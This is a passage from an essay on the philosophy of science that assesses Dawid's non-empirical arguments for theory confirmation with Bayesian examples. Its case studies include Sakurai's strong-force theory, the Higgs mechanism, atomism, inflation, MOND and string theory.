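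This seems a better criterion than the scientists' original intentions, which may be unclear and don't affect how many theories are possible. But it is harder to apply. Physicists can estimate s for grand unification because an established framework lets them survey the possible combinations of particles. They have no such survey for a wholly new kind of theory, and the experts' surprise may be the only guide to s.

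### Hindsight and selective reporting

Expert surprise is especially unreliable when people reconstruct it later. Castellani and colleagues discuss two explanations for the spread of the Indo-European languages, one linking it to the expansion of farming from Anatolia and the other to horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Each attracted supporters by tying the languages to another major prehistoric change. More recent evidence, including genetic studies, has made both more doubtful. Castellani and colleagues suggest that researchers could have been wary from the start, because the data were loose enough for someone to construct a unified story.

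That may be right, but it is easier to say once the explanations have run into difficulties. Success can distort judgement in the opposite direction. Whewell wrote about a century and a half after Newton published the law of gravity, when the law was already famous for its successes. An estimate of s is more trustworthy if scientists made it before they knew whether the theory would succeed.

Selective reporting can do even more damage. In the example with sixty possible theories, suppose scientists try their theory on a hundred further problems instead of five. It has about a 50 percent chance of solving at least two by luck. If they report two successes and only three of the failures, their audience will think the evidence favours two possible theories over sixty by almost 120 to 1, the ratio for exactly two successes in five attempts. The true ratio for at least two successes in a hundred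 attempts is about 2 to 1. If the theory solved exactly two, the full record would be overwhelming evidence against there being only two possible theories, because in that case it should have solved about fifty.

A theory's list of unexpected explanations can be misleading without anyone being dishonest, because physicists publish a connection when they find one and rarely write a paper about a problem their theory didn't help with. A popular theory also has more people trying it on more problems. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti argues that scientists should judge a favoured theory's many positive results by comparing it with an equally well-developed alternative. This would help here, because a long list of successes is weaker evidence if the rivals haven't had the same attention.

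A fair assessment would also include theories that had unexpected successes and later failed. Nowry argues that physicists could have made an equally compelling case for Henri Poincaré's theory of the luminiferous aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. One such failure would not refute an argument that only raises probabilities. The example is also a weak one, because the mature aether theory of Lorentz and Poincaré makes the same predictions as special relativity. Under Dawid's rules, the two count as one theory, so the aether's disappearance from physics does not make Poincaré's theory unviable. Several theories that made wrong predictions after a series of unexpected successes would be stronger evidence against the argument.

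### Sakurai's theory of the strong force

A historical case also raises doubt about what physicists use unexpected explanations to show. In 1960 the physicist Jun Jon Sakurai proposed a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Ruiz de Olano's *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?* examines how Sakurai defended it.

Sakurai modelled the theory on quantum electrodynamics, the successful quantum theory of electric and magnetic forces. In that theory, the strength of a particle's interaction depends only on its electric charge, whatever other forces act on it. Sakurai wanted the strong force to be universal in the same way. He based his theory on isospin, hypercharge and baryon number, which are three properties of particles, and introduced five new particles to carry the force.

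Sakurai could not derive exact predictions to compare with the plentiful experimental data on the strong force, because all but the crudest estimates came out infinite and nobody knew how to remove the infinities. He could only answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a force attracts or repels. For example, in one type of collision, pions and nucleons (protons and neutrons) attract or repel each other depending on how their isospins combine. Nobody had explained this, but it followed simply from the form of Sakurai's theory.

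Sakurai went through a series of such puzzles, which seemed unrelated and which he had not built the theory to solve. He wrote that if a theory gives ten correct yes-or-no answers, the probability that the agreement is accidental is one in 1,024. This is the chance of guessing ten coin tosses correctly, so it assumes that the answers are independent. If all ten followed from one feature that many theories could share, the chance of getting them all right by luck would be one in two. Either figure is the chance of getting ten correct answers by guessing, not the chance that the theory is wrong.

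Ruiz de Olano regards Sakurai's reasoning as a slight variation on Dawid's argument, and acknowledges that the qualitative predictions make the match imperfect. The theory predicts the direction of the force between pions and nucleons, so on Dawid's definitions that direction is ordinary empirical evidence. The non-empirical part is that one theory, built for other reasons, answered so many separate questions.

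Sakurai did not conclude that the theory was viable. The symmetry he had built it on required the five force-carrying particles to have no mass, but his explanations worked only if they had mass. He called this "perhaps the most serious objection to our theory" and had no solution. He compared the theory to Bohr's model of the atom, which physicists had rightly kept despite its difficulties, and argued that it was "at least worth trying to work out various consequences of it". The paper ended with twelve suggestions for further research.

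Ruiz de Olano concludes that Sakurai used unexpected explanations to show that the theory was worth pursuing even though it was not viable as it stood. The theory turned out to be wrong, but it was the first to combine several forces of this kind, and Sakurai showed that they could coexist without changing one another's strengths. That result later helped physicists build the standard model.

The case also matters for the meta-inductive argument, in which Dawid treats the standard model's success as evidence that arguments of this kind pick out viable theories. If physicists used these arguments partly to find promising ideas that still needed major changes, that success is weaker evidence that a theory the arguments support is viable in its present form.

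One possible reply, which Ruiz de Olano credits to McCoy, is that the unexpected explanations supported a family of theories that included Sakurai's. Some member of that family might have been viable even though Sakurai's was not. However, it is difficult to say which family this was. The most obvious repair, which Sakurai took seriously, was to add the missing masses by hand, but this would have broken the symmetry that seemed to define the family.

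## How strong the three arguments are together

Sakurai had a long list of unexpected explanations, but the theory was still wrong. Dawid thinks such a list can establish little by itself, and he takes the same view of failed searches and past successes. Each kind of observation raises a theory's probability, but nobody can show that any one of them raises it significantly. Dawid thinks physicists need at least two of the arguments, and sometimes all three, to show a significant increase.

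Each of the three arguments is open to doubt. Scientists may have missed rival theories, the problems a theory solves may have a common source, and a new theory may be unlike the field's earlier successes. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid point out that these doubts are different, so one argument can supply evidence against the doubt that threatens another.

### How the arguments support one another

A record of success is evidence against the idea that scientists miss rivals, because limited ability does not explain why their theories keep passing tests. The earlier example, in which a theory has either no rivals or nine, shows how much this could help. A failed search for rivals raised the theory's probability from 28 to 74 percent if the physicist knew that the problem was easy, to 30 percent if she knew that it was hard, and to 40 percent if she thought both equally likely.

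Now suppose she looks up three earlier theories in the field that survived similar searches, and finds that all three succeeded when tested. If the field's problems are all alike, each success had a 74 percent chance if they are easy and a 30 percent chance if they are hard. Three successes are about 16 times as likely in an easy field as in a hard one, so the probability that the problem is easy rises from 50 to 94 percent. After the failed search, the new theory's probability is now 67 percent instead of 40, although she has not changed her initial estimate of how many rivals it has.

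This supports Dawid's claim only if the new problem is no harder than the old ones, and if scientists who are bad at finding rival theories are no better than chance at picking the right theory. Scientists who are bad at finding rivals but good at picking the right theory could have a good record and still miss many rivals.

The failed search for alternatives helps the meta-inductive argument in return, since it gives Dawid a criterion for which past theories belong in the record. But assembling that record requires historical analysis that *No alternative to proliferation* calls "extremely difficult and complex". The argument's strength also depends on how many cases historians have examined, and three would be very few.

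Unexpected explanations matter most when the new theory is much harder to understand than its predecessors. Physicists may then be unable to judge what alternatives there could be, which makes the field's past successes a poor guide. Dawid answers that physicists who keep discovering unexpected connections must understand the field to some degree. That is true, but they may understand only a little. Sakurai found many such connections while unable to calculate much beyond yes-or-no answers, and judging the range of possible theories seems to take more understanding than that.

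A failed search for rival theories is more useful to the unexpected explanation argument. If a theory solves several problems because they share a common root, other theories might solve them the same way, and a search that finds no such theory makes this less likely. *No alternative to proliferation* recommends combining unexpected explanations with a policy of developing many rival theories. This policy is close in practice to relying on a failed search, though it sounds like the opposite, because a failure to find rivals is the strongest evidence when people have seriously tried to build them.

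Dawid allows that two of the three arguments may be enough, but one of them must be the argument from the field's track record. The 2017 paper concludes that significant non-empirical confirmation arises only if other theories in the field have empirical confirmation. A failed search for alternatives and a list of unexpected explanations would therefore not suffice in a field whose theories nobody has ever tested.

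### When the rise is negligible

The same example illustrates Menon's objection that a failed search may raise a theory's probability only negligibly. Suppose the physicist starts with a chance of 0.001, instead of 0.2, that the theory has no rivals. The failed search doubles that chance, as the theorem allows, but only to about 0.002, so the theory's probability rises from 0.1009 to just 0.1018.

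The failed search counts as significant only if it makes the theory probable from a wide range of starting probabilities. Suppose that "probable" means at least an even chance. In the example, the theory has an even chance without any search if the physicist gives "no rivals" a probability of 44 percent. After a failed search, 29 percent is enough, so the search widens the range only a little. A physicist who starts by giving "no rivals" a probability of 0.1 percent would reach an even chance only if scientists missed all nine rivals less than about once in 800 searches.

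Menon concludes that Dawid's project would have to succeed without this model of the no alternatives argument. According to Dawid, Menon also charges that a failed search for rivals is significant only if the starting probabilities are "gerrymandered", meaning that the probabilities for different numbers of rivals are tuned in an implausible way until the failed search has a large effect.

Suppose a physicist, without tuning the starting probabilities, considers every number of rivals from 0 to 99 equally likely and treats the known theory as a random pick from all the possible ones. The theory's probability starts at about 5 percent. If scientists have a 10 percent chance of finding each rival, independently of the others, a failed search raises that probability to 26 percent, which is well short of an even chance but not negligible.

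The result is fragile for a different reason. If the physicist also thinks there is an even chance that the problem is too hard for anyone to find a single rival, the theory's final probability is only 7 percent. In this example, the result depends most on whether scientists would have found a rival, which no choice of starting probabilities for the number of rivals can settle.

Dawid replies that a field's success makes the necessary starting probabilities plausible. This is a good reply to anyone who treats those probabilities as a matter of taste. Suppose only one theory in a thousand lacked rivals and the others had nine each. About one theory in ten should then succeed when tested, and the chance of eight out of ten succeeding would be about four in ten million. A physicist who learned that eight out of ten had succeeded could not reasonably keep 0.001 as the probability that the next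 theory of the same kind lacks rivals.

The reply does not show that the theorem provides significant support on its own. Dawid and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that scientists with different starting probabilities will disagree about how much a failed search shows. They also maintained that the effect can in principle be large, even without the meta-inductive argument. Both points are correct, and Menon can accept them. Whether the effect is large or negligible depends on information about the field, which is not part of the theorem.

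### Adding a track record

A field's record can also change the estimate of how many rivals a theory has. It might, for example, raise the earlier physicist's probability of "no rivals" from 0.2 to 0.6. If everything else stays the same, including her uncertainty about whether the problem is hard, the theory's probability before the search is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If the search fails, the probability of no rivals rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, and the theory's probability rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.78.

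| Probability that the theory is adequate | Before the search | After it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the track record | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| With the track record | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Most of the increase here comes from the record. By itself it adds 36 percentage points, while the failed search adds 12 without the record and about 14 with it. The record multiplies the odds of "no rivals" against "nine rivals" by six, and the failed search doubles them.

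Together the arguments multiply the odds by twelve, so the theory reaches an even chance for anyone who starts with at least a 6 percent probability of no rivals. That covers a much wider range of starting probabilities than with the failed search alone, and it is the best case for Dawid's view that the arguments can be significant in combination. The physicist who starts at 0.001 would still end at only 11 percent, unless the record were much stronger.

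These proportions depend on invented numbers. A failed search could support the theory more than the record does if the search would almost certainly have found any rival. If the physicist knew that the problem was easy, the failed search alone would raise the theory's probability to 74 percent. But the most obvious way to learn that scientists in a field are good at finding rivals is to check the same record of how theories without known rivals have fared.

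So it matters a great deal which idea the record of past successes supports. *What Naturalness Measures*, for example, distinguishes a structural core of naturalness, which does not depend on taste, from a further notion that the paper rejects. It concludes that past successes support only the core, which was already well grounded. A physicist who raised "no rivals" from 0.2 to 0.6 because of successes that belonged to a different idea would get the same impressive figures in the table, but those figures would be worthless.

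### Counting the same evidence twice

The step from 0.64 to 0.78 may count the failed search twice, depending on how the physicist chose the past theories. If she chose them because they too had survived a search, as Dawid recommends, the figure should stay at 0.64. If she chose them for a shared theoretical approach, which Dawid and colleagues also allow, she can add the failed search as new evidence.

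The physicist can use both without counting anything twice, but she has to keep track of what each figure describes. In the calculation with three past successes, she used the earlier searches only to judge how hard the field's problems are. She then used the new search once, to judge the new theory.

Unexpected explanations and a failed search for rivals can overlap in a less obvious way, because a theory's popularity alone could produce both. If most physicists in a field work on one theory, they will discover many of its unexpected connections, and few people will be left to look for rivals. Suppose each observation is twice as likely if the theory has no rivals as if it has nine. The first then raises the theory's probability from 28 to 40 percent. The second raises it to 55 percent if the two are independent, but leaves it at 40 if it adds nothing once the first is known.

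An unnamed speaker at Oxford's Ockham Society (2025) proposed that the no alternatives argument is sound only if someone shows that the social features that could explain a failed search for alternatives are absent. A Bayesian doesn't need to show this much, because a failed search can support a theory even when another explanation remains possible. But a physicist does need some reason to think the other explanation is unlikely, or the support may be negligible. She also needs to ask whether the same social feature would explain away a second argument.

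Even if the three observations are entirely independent, they all support the theory through the limits hypothesis. Dawid counts this as an advantage because it lets the arguments strengthen one another, but it also exposes all three to the same mistake. If there is a 30 percent chance that physicists have the wrong idea of what an acceptable theory must look like, and the theory is not viable in that case however few rivals it has, the figure of 0.78 falls to about 0.54. Even certainty that the theory had no rivals could not raise it above 0.70.

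A failed search for alternatives cannot remove this ceiling, because scientists search under the same requirements that may be wrong. Past successes might raise the ceiling somewhat, since they show that similar requirements have led to viable theories before. This is another reason the record matters, but the record helps only if the requirements that worked for the old problems also suit the new one.

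The whole account does not necessarily collapse if one argument fails. In the example, a physicist who discovers that nobody looked seriously for rivals can discard the failed search and still give the theory a probability of 64 percent. If she instead discovers that the record is unreliable, the probability would fall to 40 percent. It could fall further, to barely above her initial 28 percent, if the record was also her reason for thinking that scientists would have found a rival.

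## Four cases outside string theory

To check whether Dawid's three arguments favour the right theories, philosophers have to apply them to real ones, because invented numbers can only illustrate how the arguments might combine. They have applied the arguments to the Higgs mechanism and atoms, which physicists now accept, and to cosmic inflation and modified Newtonian dynamics, which no test has settled.

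### The Higgs mechanism

In the early 1960s physicists tried to describe the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, with the kind of theory that had worked for electromagnetism. Such theories have gauge symmetry, which means their equations keep the same form when one changes the fields in a certain way at each point in space and time. Gauge symmetry helps physicists calculate finite answers, but it prevents them from simply writing a mass for each particle into the equations. Observations implied that the particles that carry the weak force have mass.

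In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists got around this problem by proposing a field that has a nonzero value everywhere in space. Particles acquire mass by interacting with the field, and the equations keep their symmetry. In 1967 Steven Weinberg built this mechanism into a theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces, which became part of the standard model.

Dawid regards the mechanism as a clear example of a theory that physicists trusted on non-empirical grounds. William Wolf, in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, sets out the reasoning in four steps:

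1. Physicists needed quantum field theory to describe fast-moving particles at atomic scales and below.
2. To calculate how particles interact, they needed a renormalisable theory, meaning one whose infinities they could remove systematically.
3. Renormalisable theories need gauge symmetry.
4. A theory with gauge symmetry and massive particles needs the Higgs mechanism.

On this account, physicists knew of no other way to meet all these requirements. The first three steps had also led to many correct predictions, which supplied a meta-inductive argument. There was even a modest unexpected explanation. According to Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, physicists devised the mechanism to give mass to the carriers of the weak force and found that it could also give mass to particles of matter. The explanation is modest because the mechanism doesn't predict those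 masses.

Dawid and colleagues write that particle physicists had strongly supported a no alternatives argument for the Higgs mechanism since the 1980s and expected the LHC to find some kind of Higgs particle. Wolf thinks that not finding one would have been a catastrophe for the field.

A survey from the time gives a different impression. In autumn 2011, shortly before the first signs of the particle, Mättig and Stöltzner asked physicists how likely the LHC was to find "the Standard Model Higgs boson", the single elementary particle in the simplest version of the Higgs mechanism. The LHC was powerful enough to find this particle if it existed. About 10 percent of the physicists contacted replied, 1,435 in all. Roughly 35 percent of them gave the discovery a chance of 40 percent or less. Only slightly more, 41 percent of the theorists and 36 percent of the experimentalists, gave it a chance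 of at least 60 percent. One experimentalist said in an interview that unsuccessful searches had led people to doubt that the Higgs particle was a "done deal".

These accounts are compatible because they concern different claims. Wells (2016), in *The theoretical physics ecosystem behind the discovery of the Higgs boson*, reports that nearly all experts accepted the mechanism but that many thought it naive to expect an elementary Higgs particle. In every known case of similar symmetry breaking, the field only described the collective behaviour of familiar particles, such as pairs of electrons in a superconductor. The Nobel laureate Martinus Veltman said of the standard model's version in 1997, "I really don't believe that".

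The lack of rivals could therefore support only the general mechanism, not any particular version of it, because the versions were known rivals to one another. Physicists knew that there might be one Higgs field or several, and that the Higgs particle might be elementary or made of smaller parts. Someone who was 90 percent sure of the mechanism and considered three versions equally likely would give each version only a 30 percent chance.

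Even the general mechanism was less inescapable than the four steps suggest. Wells points out that Sheldon Glashow's 1961 theory inserted the masses by hand and still correctly predicted the massive carriers of the weak force. From the 1970s, physicists also came to understand that a theory can work well at low energies without being renormalisable, which weakens the second step. Inserting masses by hand does lead to inconsistencies, but these show only that the theory needs some addition, which might not include a Higgs particle. Theorists explored such possibilities seriously, and Wells counts more than 1,200 publications on "Higgsless" theories and two related approaches that modelled the symmetry breaking on superconductivity.

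In July 2012 two teams at the LHC announced a new particle with a mass of about 125 GeV. Its measured properties have matched those of the simplest Higgs particle, though Wells noted in 2016 that the measurements were accurate only to about 10 percent. The discovery immediately eliminated the Higgsless theories. *Polydoxon Transformations and Scientific Reward in Physics* (2026) attributes most of the excitement to this sudden loss of rivals. If that is right, physicists must have taken those rivals seriously. The discovery did not rule out theories in which the Higgs particle is composite or belongs to a larger family, but the LHC had not found the other new particles that many physicists expected from them.

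It is hard to tell how much the failed search for rivals contributed to physicists' trust in the mechanism. Wolf argues that the standard model would contradict observation without the mechanism, since it would describe all the particles as massless. If so, the standard model's successful predictions were already empirical evidence for the mechanism. Precise measurements at an earlier collider had also indicated indirectly that the Higgs particle was lighter than 157 GeV. Physicists were right to trust the mechanism before they found the particle, but they never had to rely on non-empirical grounds alone.

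### Atoms and Perrin's experiments

The history of atomism shows more directly how judgements about rivals can affect the interpretation of data. Most nineteenth-century scientists thought that nobody could "discover" an object too small to observe. By the early twentieth century, physicists and chemists universally accepted atoms. In *The Role of Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment in the Acceptance of Atomism* (2020; journal publication 2021), Dawid connects this change to a shift in what scientists counted as confirmation. He argues that scientists had begun to include meta-empirical reasoning without explicitly recognising it.

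Atoms had been useful to scientists for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century* notes that by the end of the nineteenth century nobody disputed that the properties of chemical compounds depend on atomic structure. The kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules, had impressive successes between 1860 and 1885 but ran into difficulties. Many scientists at first treated atoms as a convenient device for organising observations. *Realism and instrumentalism in 19th-century atomism* (1979) attributes the gradual shift to treating them as real partly to the theory's growing predictive power.

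Jean Perrin's 1908 experiments on tiny grains suspended in liquid allowed him to calculate Avogadro's number. He eventually supported the existence of atoms with thirteen different derivations of this number. *Non-Empirical Physics from a Historical Perspective* (Ruiz de Olano, Dawid and McCoy) summarises Dawid's view that the experiments were not enough by themselves. In his view, defenders of atoms also had to convince their opponents that nothing else could explain the data, and they used all three meta-empirical arguments to do so.

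A calculation illustrates McCoy's point that Perrin's argument depends on what other theories of matter there could be. Suppose a chemist in 1908 thinks there is a 50 percent chance that atoms exist and a 50 percent chance that some unknown theory is right instead. If atoms exist, the thirteen values are certain to agree. Seeing them agree raises the probability of atoms to 67 percent if the chemist thinks the unknown theory had a 50 percent chance of producing the same agreement, and to 99 percent if the chemist puts that chance at 1 percent.

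De Baerdemaeker and Dawid say that atomism had no serious competitor when Perrin did his work, so only unknown rivals remained a concern. The agreement among his results could also count as an example of unexpected explanation. Scientists had used atoms to explain chemical compounds and the behaviour of gases, and atoms now also explained the movements of grains in a liquid.

However, the experiments persuaded at least one sceptic whom the earlier arguments had not. *Atom's empirical eve* (2007) compares three scientists with strong views about empirical evidence. James Clerk Maxwell defended atomic physics. Wilhelm Ostwald at first rejected it despite its earlier successes, but changed his mind because of experiments by J. J. Thomson and Perrin. Pierre Duhem never accepted it, even after Perrin's results.

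It is also unclear how many opponents resisted because alternatives had not been ruled out. Van Fraassen (2009) contrasts two explanations of their resistance. The historian Stephen Brush attributed much of it to a philosophical reaction against mechanistic and materialist science, while the philosopher Penelope Maddy regards the dispute as purely scientific. If Brush is right, some opponents objected to this style of explanation itself, and a failed search for alternatives would not have answered their objection.

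Dawid adds that the success of atomism led physicists to adopt more permissive standards, which let them claim to have detected other microscopic particles. But as in the supernova case, physicists used meta-empirical reasoning alongside plenty of data, not instead of it.

### Cosmic inflation

Inflation also has data in its favour, but they are less decisive. Alexei Starobinsky in 1980 and Alan Guth in 1981 were exploring what ideas from high-energy physics implied about the early universe, and each found that it could have expanded exponentially for a brief period. In the modern version of the theory, a field somewhat like the Higgs field drives the expansion.

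Wolf considers the unexpected explanation argument particularly strong here. Guth soon realised that inflation could solve two puzzles in the standard big bang model:

- The horizon problem is that radiation left over from the early universe has almost the same temperature in every direction, varying by about one part in 100,000. In the standard model, most of the regions it comes from could never have influenced one another. With inflation, they were in contact before the expansion drove them apart.
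- The flatness problem is that space has almost no overall curvature, although in the standard model even a slight early curvature would have grown rapidly. Inflation stretches space so much that it becomes nearly flat, almost regardless of its initial shape.

Inflation also turned out to explain how galaxies began, although nobody had designed it to. It would have enlarged tiny quantum fluctuations into slight differences in density, which gravity later turned into galaxies and galaxy clusters. Cosmologists used the theory to predict the statistical pattern of these differences long before they could measure it, and the measurements agree well with the prediction.

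I think explaining the origin of galaxies is the more impressive of these successes. A single process that smooths and stretches space solves both the horizon and flatness problems, so solving them should probably not count as two independent successes.

The no alternatives argument is much weaker. In some rival theories, called "bouncing" theories, the universe slowly contracted before it began to expand, and the contraction made it smooth and flat. The change from contraction to expansion often makes the equations unstable, and theorists have had to modify gravity to prevent this. One leading version also needs an extra field to produce the right differences in density. But bouncing theories can avoid the objection that a universe emerging from a singularity would probably be too disordered for inflation to start.

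Most cosmologists still prefer inflation, but Wolf thinks it is too early to draw a firm conclusion from the search for rivals, because physicists are still working out how good the rivals are. According to Wolf, Dawid and McCoy largely agree about this and about the unexpected explanations.

Dawid and McCoy disagree with Wolf about the meta-inductive argument for inflation. In 2023 Dawid and McCoy argued that inflation benefits from two records of success. Particle physicists have successfully constructed theories with fields of the relevant type, and cosmologists have successfully applied general relativity at distances vastly greater than those at which it was first tested. Wolf replies that inflation is not connected to established theories in the way earlier successes were.

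General relativity implies that a static universe is unstable, so anyone who trusted the theory had good reason to expect the universe to expand or contract. It also implies that gravitational waves exist, and physicists announced in 2016 that they had detected them directly. Inflation, by contrast, does not follow from general relativity or the standard model of particle physics. The big bang model can also agree with observation without inflation, whereas the standard model needed the Higgs mechanism to do so. Without inflation, the universe must have started in a very special state, but physicists have no well-defined way to calculate how improbable that state is.

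Wolf concludes that inflation's explanatory advantages are a good reason to work on it, but that there is not yet a compelling non-empirical case for believing it. Only one of the three arguments is strong, and Dawid requires at least two.

Wolf sets a stricter standard for the meta-inductive argument than Dawid does. If a prediction follows from a well-tested theory, physicists can trust it because they trust the theory, without asking how often similar theories have succeeded. Inflation could still gain support if other theories introduced to explain suspiciously special conditions have often succeeded. But it is not obvious that they have, since low-energy supersymmetry had a similar motivation and the LHC has not found it.

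The data leave the question open. Measurements by the WMAP and Planck satellites agree closely with inflation's general predictions about flatness, uniformity and differences in density. Most versions of inflation also produce gravitational waves, but their strength varies greatly between versions. A well-known claim to have found these waves proved false. The Planck results that Wolf cites limit r, a measure of the waves' strength relative to the density differences, to less than 0.10. This limit counts against many of the simplest models, but many others are consistent with it. One survey lists 74 models with just one field.

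If cosmologists detected gravitational waves with the right properties, the evidence for inflation would be stronger and the theory would have fewer viable rivals. A detection alone would not be enough, because some bouncing theories and even some processes in a universe without inflation could produce such waves.

### Modified Newtonian dynamics

Modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, also has striking unexpected successes, but unlike inflation, it has a rival that most experts prefer. In Newton's theory, stars far from the centre of a galaxy should orbit more slowly than stars closer in, but observed speeds stay roughly constant with distance. Most cosmologists conclude that galaxies contain dark matter, invisible material whose gravity keeps the outer stars moving fast. In 1983 Milgrom proposed changing the law of motion instead.

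Milgrom's law differs from Newton's when accelerations are far below a constant a<sub>0</sub>, about 1.2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres per second squared. If g is the acceleration that Newton's theory predicts, the actual acceleration a satisfies a²/a<sub>0</sub> = g. A star moving at speed V in a circle of radius R has an acceleration of V²/R. Far from the centre of a galaxy with mass M, g is GM/R², where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Substituting both gives

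$$\frac{1}{a_0}\left(\frac{V^2}{R}\right)^2=\frac{GM}{R^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V^4=GMa_0$$

The radius cancels out, so the speed doesn't fall with distance. The formula also implies that a galaxy rotating twice as fast as another contains sixteen times as much ordinary matter, and later observations found a tight relation of this kind. That is surprising if dark matter exists, because the rotation speed should then depend on the dark matter too. MOND also predicts how the discrepancy with Newton's theory varies with acceleration, and the same value of a<sub>0</sub> works in each case.

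MOND does much worse on larger scales. It does not successfully describe galaxy clusters, and physicists have struggled to make it compatible with relativity. One relativistic version failed when gravitational waves and light from the same neutron-star collision arrived at nearly the same time. Dark matter helps explain galaxy clusters, the radiation left over from the early universe and the growth of large structures.

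MOND's defenders often cite the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, who emphasised risky predictions. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reply that neither philosopher gives a basis for judging which theory is more likely to be viable. They therefore reconstruct the defence as two no alternatives arguments and an unexpected explanation argument, and reject all three.

One of the no alternatives arguments for MOND is that dark matter is unscientific because no observation could refute it, since physicists can always propose another kind of particle when a search for one fails. If so, MOND would be the only scientific theory left. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid agree that a theory compatible with every possible observation cannot gain support from their method. But dark matter is difficult to test only because physicists do not yet know enough about it. Particular versions make testable predictions,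 and not knowing which version is right does not make dark matter less likely to exist.

The other no alternatives argument rests on the claim that dark matter, though scientific, does not properly explain the regularities in galaxies. Computer simulations with dark matter have broadly reproduced the relation between mass and speed. Defenders of MOND object that the simulations have many adjustable settings, which modellers can tune to get the desired result. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid answer that a regularity can emerge from complicated processes without following directly from simple equations. Preferring a simpler explanation is not a reason to think that the right theory will provide one.

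Both arguments rule out dark matter by setting stricter requirements for an acceptable theory, but neither gives a good reason to expect the viable theory to meet them.

De Baerdemaeker and Dawid reject the unexpected explanation argument because it concerns only theories nobody has thought of. Suppose a physicist gives MOND a 10 percent chance, dark matter 60 percent and unknown theories 30 percent. She takes MOND's unexpected successes as a sign that there are fewer unknown theories, and lowers their share to 10 percent. If nothing else changes, MOND rises to about 13 percent and dark matter to about 77 percent, so dark matter is still six times as likely as MOND.

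MOND's defenders can answer that its successful predictions still favour it over dark matter. David Merritt argues that Milgrom's predictions could easily have failed, whereas dark matter gave no reason to expect the same regularities. Stacy McGaugh writes of MOND's repeated successes, "I do not see how this can be a fluke." He accepts that simulations may be able to imitate the data but suspects that they do so only because modellers can adjust them.

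This answer is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on a lack of alternatives. Suppose the evidence from larger scales makes dark matter 100 times as likely as MOND. If the regularities in galaxies were certain under MOND but had a 5 percent chance under dark matter, observing them would reduce that advantage to 5 to 1. If better simulations raised the 5 percent to 50 percent, the advantage would be 50 to 1. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid accept that the successful predictions are the best evidence for MOND, but they think this evidence is weaker than it looks because dark matter may eventually explain the same regularities.

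### What case studies can show

The MOND study shows that Dawid's account doesn't endorse every theory whose supporters use similar arguments. This gives some support to his claim that the method discriminates well enough to be a useful indicator of viability. But De Baerdemaeker and Dawid start from cosmologists' low opinion of MOND, so their study shows only that the method can lead to the same judgment as the majority's, without showing that this judgment is right. The inflation case cannot settle whether the method works either, since nobody knows whether inflation is viable.

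That leaves the Higgs mechanism and atomism, both of which succeeded. These two successes don't show how often unviable theories also have strong meta-empirical support, and the value of that support as evidence depends on how often they do. Suppose that a theory has a 50 percent chance of being viable, and that 90 percent of viable theories have strong meta-empirical support before anyone tests them. If 80 percent of unviable theories have it too, learning that the theory has such support raises its probability of being viable only to about 53 percent. If only 10 percent of unviable theories have it, the probability rises to 90 percent.

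Wolf acknowledges that many theories that seemed to have no rivals or explained a great deal later turned out to be wrong. Sakurai's theory of the strong force, for example, failed despite offering many unexpected explanations. To estimate how much Dawid's arguments raise a theory's probability, historians would need to count the failed theories that had at least two of the arguments in their favour.

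It is easy to choose cases that favour one side. Ruiz de Olano and colleagues observe that defenders of string theory tend to emphasise unification and elegance in the history of physics, while critics emphasise experiments. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid dismiss Milgrom's comparisons between MOND and famous past successes as cherry-picking at best. A defence of Dawid's account that relies mainly on atoms and the Higgs particle raises the same worry.

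Another problem is that historians can choose which claim to assess after they know the result. If the LHC had found a composite Higgs particle, they could have said that physicists were right to trust the general mechanism. If it had found no Higgs, they could have said that the Higgsless theories had always been serious rivals, so the no alternatives argument never applied.

Asking scientists for their views before a test helps to avoid this, as long as the questions concern the right claim. The 2011 survey was about the chance of finding the standard model's Higgs particle. But Dawid says that physicists' failure to find alternatives supported the general mechanism, and the survey doesn't directly measure how much they trusted that.

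## String theory as the disputed case

Dawid developed his account for string theory, whose characteristic effects lie far beyond the reach of present experiments. Nobody can therefore check physicists' beliefs about the theory against experimental results, as historians can for the Higgs particle using what the LHC found.

String theory addresses a conflict between quantum mechanics and general relativity. The string theorist Joseph Polchinski (2015), in *String theory to the rescue*, explains it using a length that Max Planck calculated in 1899 from the speed of light c, Newton's constant G and his own constant ħ:

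$$l_P=\sqrt{\hbar G/c^3}\approx 1.6\times 10^{-33}\ \text{cm}$$

In a quantum theory of point-like particles, the strength of gravity at a distance d is roughly (l<sub>P</sub>/d)². At 10<sup>−17</sup> cm, about the smallest distance the LHC can probe, the strength is about 3 × 10<sup>−32</sup>, far too small to notice. At the Planck length it is about 1, and at shorter distances it keeps growing. A quantum calculation has to add up effects from all distances, however short, so it gives infinite answers. Spreading the interaction over a small region would help, but relativity ties space to time, and most ways of doing this let effects precede their causes or give probabilities that don't add up to 1. Replacing particles with strings spreads out the interaction without causing either problem.

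String theory does make predictions at these distances. The physicist Matt Strassler (2013) gives the example of two electrons that collide head-on, each at a million million million GeV or more. In the simplest form of the theory, they should almost never scatter at large angles. The LHC gives each proton less than ten thousand GeV. According to Caltech's *string theory emerges from almost nothing*, a direct test would require a collider the size of a galaxy.

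### Rivals and the statement of the problem

The no alternatives argument for string theory is that physicists have found no other consistent theory of all the forces, including gravity. If the goal is only a quantum theory of gravity, there are several other candidates. Loop quantum gravity gives areas and volumes a smallest possible size. Causal set theory builds spacetime from separate points linked only by cause and effect. In asymptotic safety, gravity remains a quantum field theory, but its strength levels off at very short distances. None of these theories is complete, but neither is string theory. Polchinski concedes that "we do not yet know the full form of the equations".

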